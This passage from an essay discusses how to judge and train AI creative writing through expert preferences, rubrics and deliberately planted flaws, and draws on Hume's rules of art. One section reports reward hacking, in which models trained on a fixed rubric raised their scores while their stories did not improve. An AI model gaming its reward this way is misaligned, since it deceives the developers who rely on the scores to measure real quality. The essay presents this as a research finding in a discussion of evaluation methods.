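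That experiment used the reward to select texts, not to train the writing model. *Rewarding Creativity* did use the reward in training, and people preferred the resulting stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro's in 59% of comparisons and preferred Gemini's in 25%. The study describes these people only as annotators, so they may not have been screenwriters. Motwani and colleagues did use professional annotators, who preferred the trained model's stories 70.5% of the time. But the reward used to train that model came from a copy of the model judging pairs of stories, not from experts' preferences.

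The right test would be to train a model on experts' preferences and then ask different experts, without telling them which text is which, whether its writing had improved. None of these studies quite does that. Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment comes closest because its experts judged blind, but the model they liked was trained on acclaimed books, not on anyone's judgments of AI prose. Windsor would probably approve of that choice, since he thinks a standard of taste should start from admired works rather than from critics.

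### Rubrics as rules of art

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a text, and the nearest thing in this field to Hume's rules of art. A good rubric can make judgments much more accurate. In *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators judged 100 pairs of AI answers and picked the right one 92% of the time with human-written rubrics, but only 61% of the time with AI-written ones. However, the benchmark isn't mainly about literature, and if the people who wrote the rubrics knew which answer was supposed to win, their rubrics may have revealed it.

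Examples may help an AI judge agree with experts even more than rules do. Feng and colleagues gave an AI judge a rubric and a reference text, usually by a professional writer, and measured how often it ranked two texts as the experts had. They then removed the rubric or the reference.

| Task | Rubric and reference | Without the rubric | Without the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filling in a missing passage | 88% | 76% | 72% |
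| Expanding an outline | 88% | 78% | 64% |
| Revising a draft | 90% | 74% | 64% |
| Writing a whole piece | 92% | 72% | 56% |

Removing the reference did more harm on every task. This fits Hume's view that critics need practice in comparison. For at least one task, though, the experts also had a reference text. Some of the agreement may come from both sides comparing texts with the same reference, which would count against a good story that took a different approach.

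Rubrics also help much less with fiction than with factual writing. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a rubric raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on one set of research reports from 47% to 71%, but on creative writing only from 53% to 57%. Rubrics didn't improve most of the other judges' accuracy on creative writing. A judge can check whether a report covers the topics it should, but applying a criterion such as "the characters are believable" takes mostly the same judgment as assessing the story without a rubric.

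A model trained on a fixed rubric can also learn to satisfy the criteria without writing better stories. When Motwani and colleagues trained a model this way, its rubric scores climbed steadily, but its stories did not consistently improve. When they trained models on one criterion at a time, such as character development, the models kept improving on that criterion, but the overall quality of their stories peaked after about 100 training steps and then fell.

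Their remedy adds a new criterion every 100 steps and has the judge compare stories instead of scoring them. On one test, the resulting model beat the original 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained with a fixed rubric and scores. Comparisons alone reached 69.6%, so most of the improvement came from comparing stories rather than adding criteria. One of the AI judges, Claude 4.5 Opus, preferred the new stories in 59% of direct comparisons, although it gave them a slightly lower rubric score than the old ones.

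Some qualities that good readers respond to may also be hard to put into a rubric. Spangher, Ho and colleagues had one AI model label texts according to a concept, then showed the labelled texts to a second model and asked it to work out the instruction. The second model did well with concepts that depend on a local pattern, such as a joke ending with a surprise, but not with others, such as "comic voice". The researchers estimate that larger models wouldn't solve the problem. People agreed at least moderately on 76% of the concepts that models struggled with, so human readers can share a standard that an AI judge can't pick up from a description.

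### Putting a key in the cask

Expert raters don't need to write as well as the model they are judging, because people can usually recognise better work than they can produce, and so can models. Motwani and colleagues had a model compare several of its own stories and choose one. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, tended to rate the chosen story higher than a single attempt, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from.

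But this ability must have limits. An expert who can't perceive the difference between two very good stories still has to pick one. If experts rely on a shared cue, such as a neat ending, their agreement will stay high even though they have stopped judging quality. Some of the writers Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed doubted they could still tell good AI prose from human prose.

Sancho's kinsmen could prove their palates only because somebody had dropped a key in the cask. An experimenter can test judges of writing in a similar way by deliberately adding flaws to a story. An editor would damage a copy of a strong story, for example by letting a character mention something she hasn't yet learned, replacing an exact image with a cliché, or moving a scene to where it no longer makes sense. Raters would see both versions, choose the better one and say what was wrong with the other. Since the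 editor knows exactly what changed, the raters' answers could be checked against those changes, unlike verdicts on two unrelated stories.

The flaws should vary in size. An editor could flatten five lines of a story, then three, then one, much as Bende and Nordin tested tasters with faint traces of citral. The point at which raters do no better than guessing would show roughly how small a difference they can detect. Some pairs should contain only harmless changes, because a rater who condemns every altered passage will find all the flaws without being able to tell them from harmless changes.

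Researchers already use planted material to check AI systems. Spangher, Ho and colleagues planted simple rules to make sure their method could recover them, and Nik Khah and Bahreini found that an AI judge rated scrambled stories as more creative than the originals. Developers could screen human raters in the same way before training on their choices.

Professional edits, like those behind *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, supply ready-made pairs, but they make a weaker answer key than continuity errors, which are mistakes regardless of taste. An editor who cuts an adjective is only giving another expert opinion. If several editors independently made the same cut, a rater's failure to notice the difference would be more worrying, though the editors might all have learned the same rule.

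Even a good answer key can confirm only that a rater detects the planted flaws, just as the key in the barrel confirmed only that Sancho's kinsmen had tasted iron and leather. A rater could find every planted error and still care about nothing else, like the readers in Diederich's study who concentrated on punctuation. Editors also can't plant a kind of excellence that no editor has thought of, so the test can't show whether a rater would recognise one. Developers could reasonably use planted flaws to reject raters who miss them, but passing the test wouldn't be enough to show that someone is a good judge.
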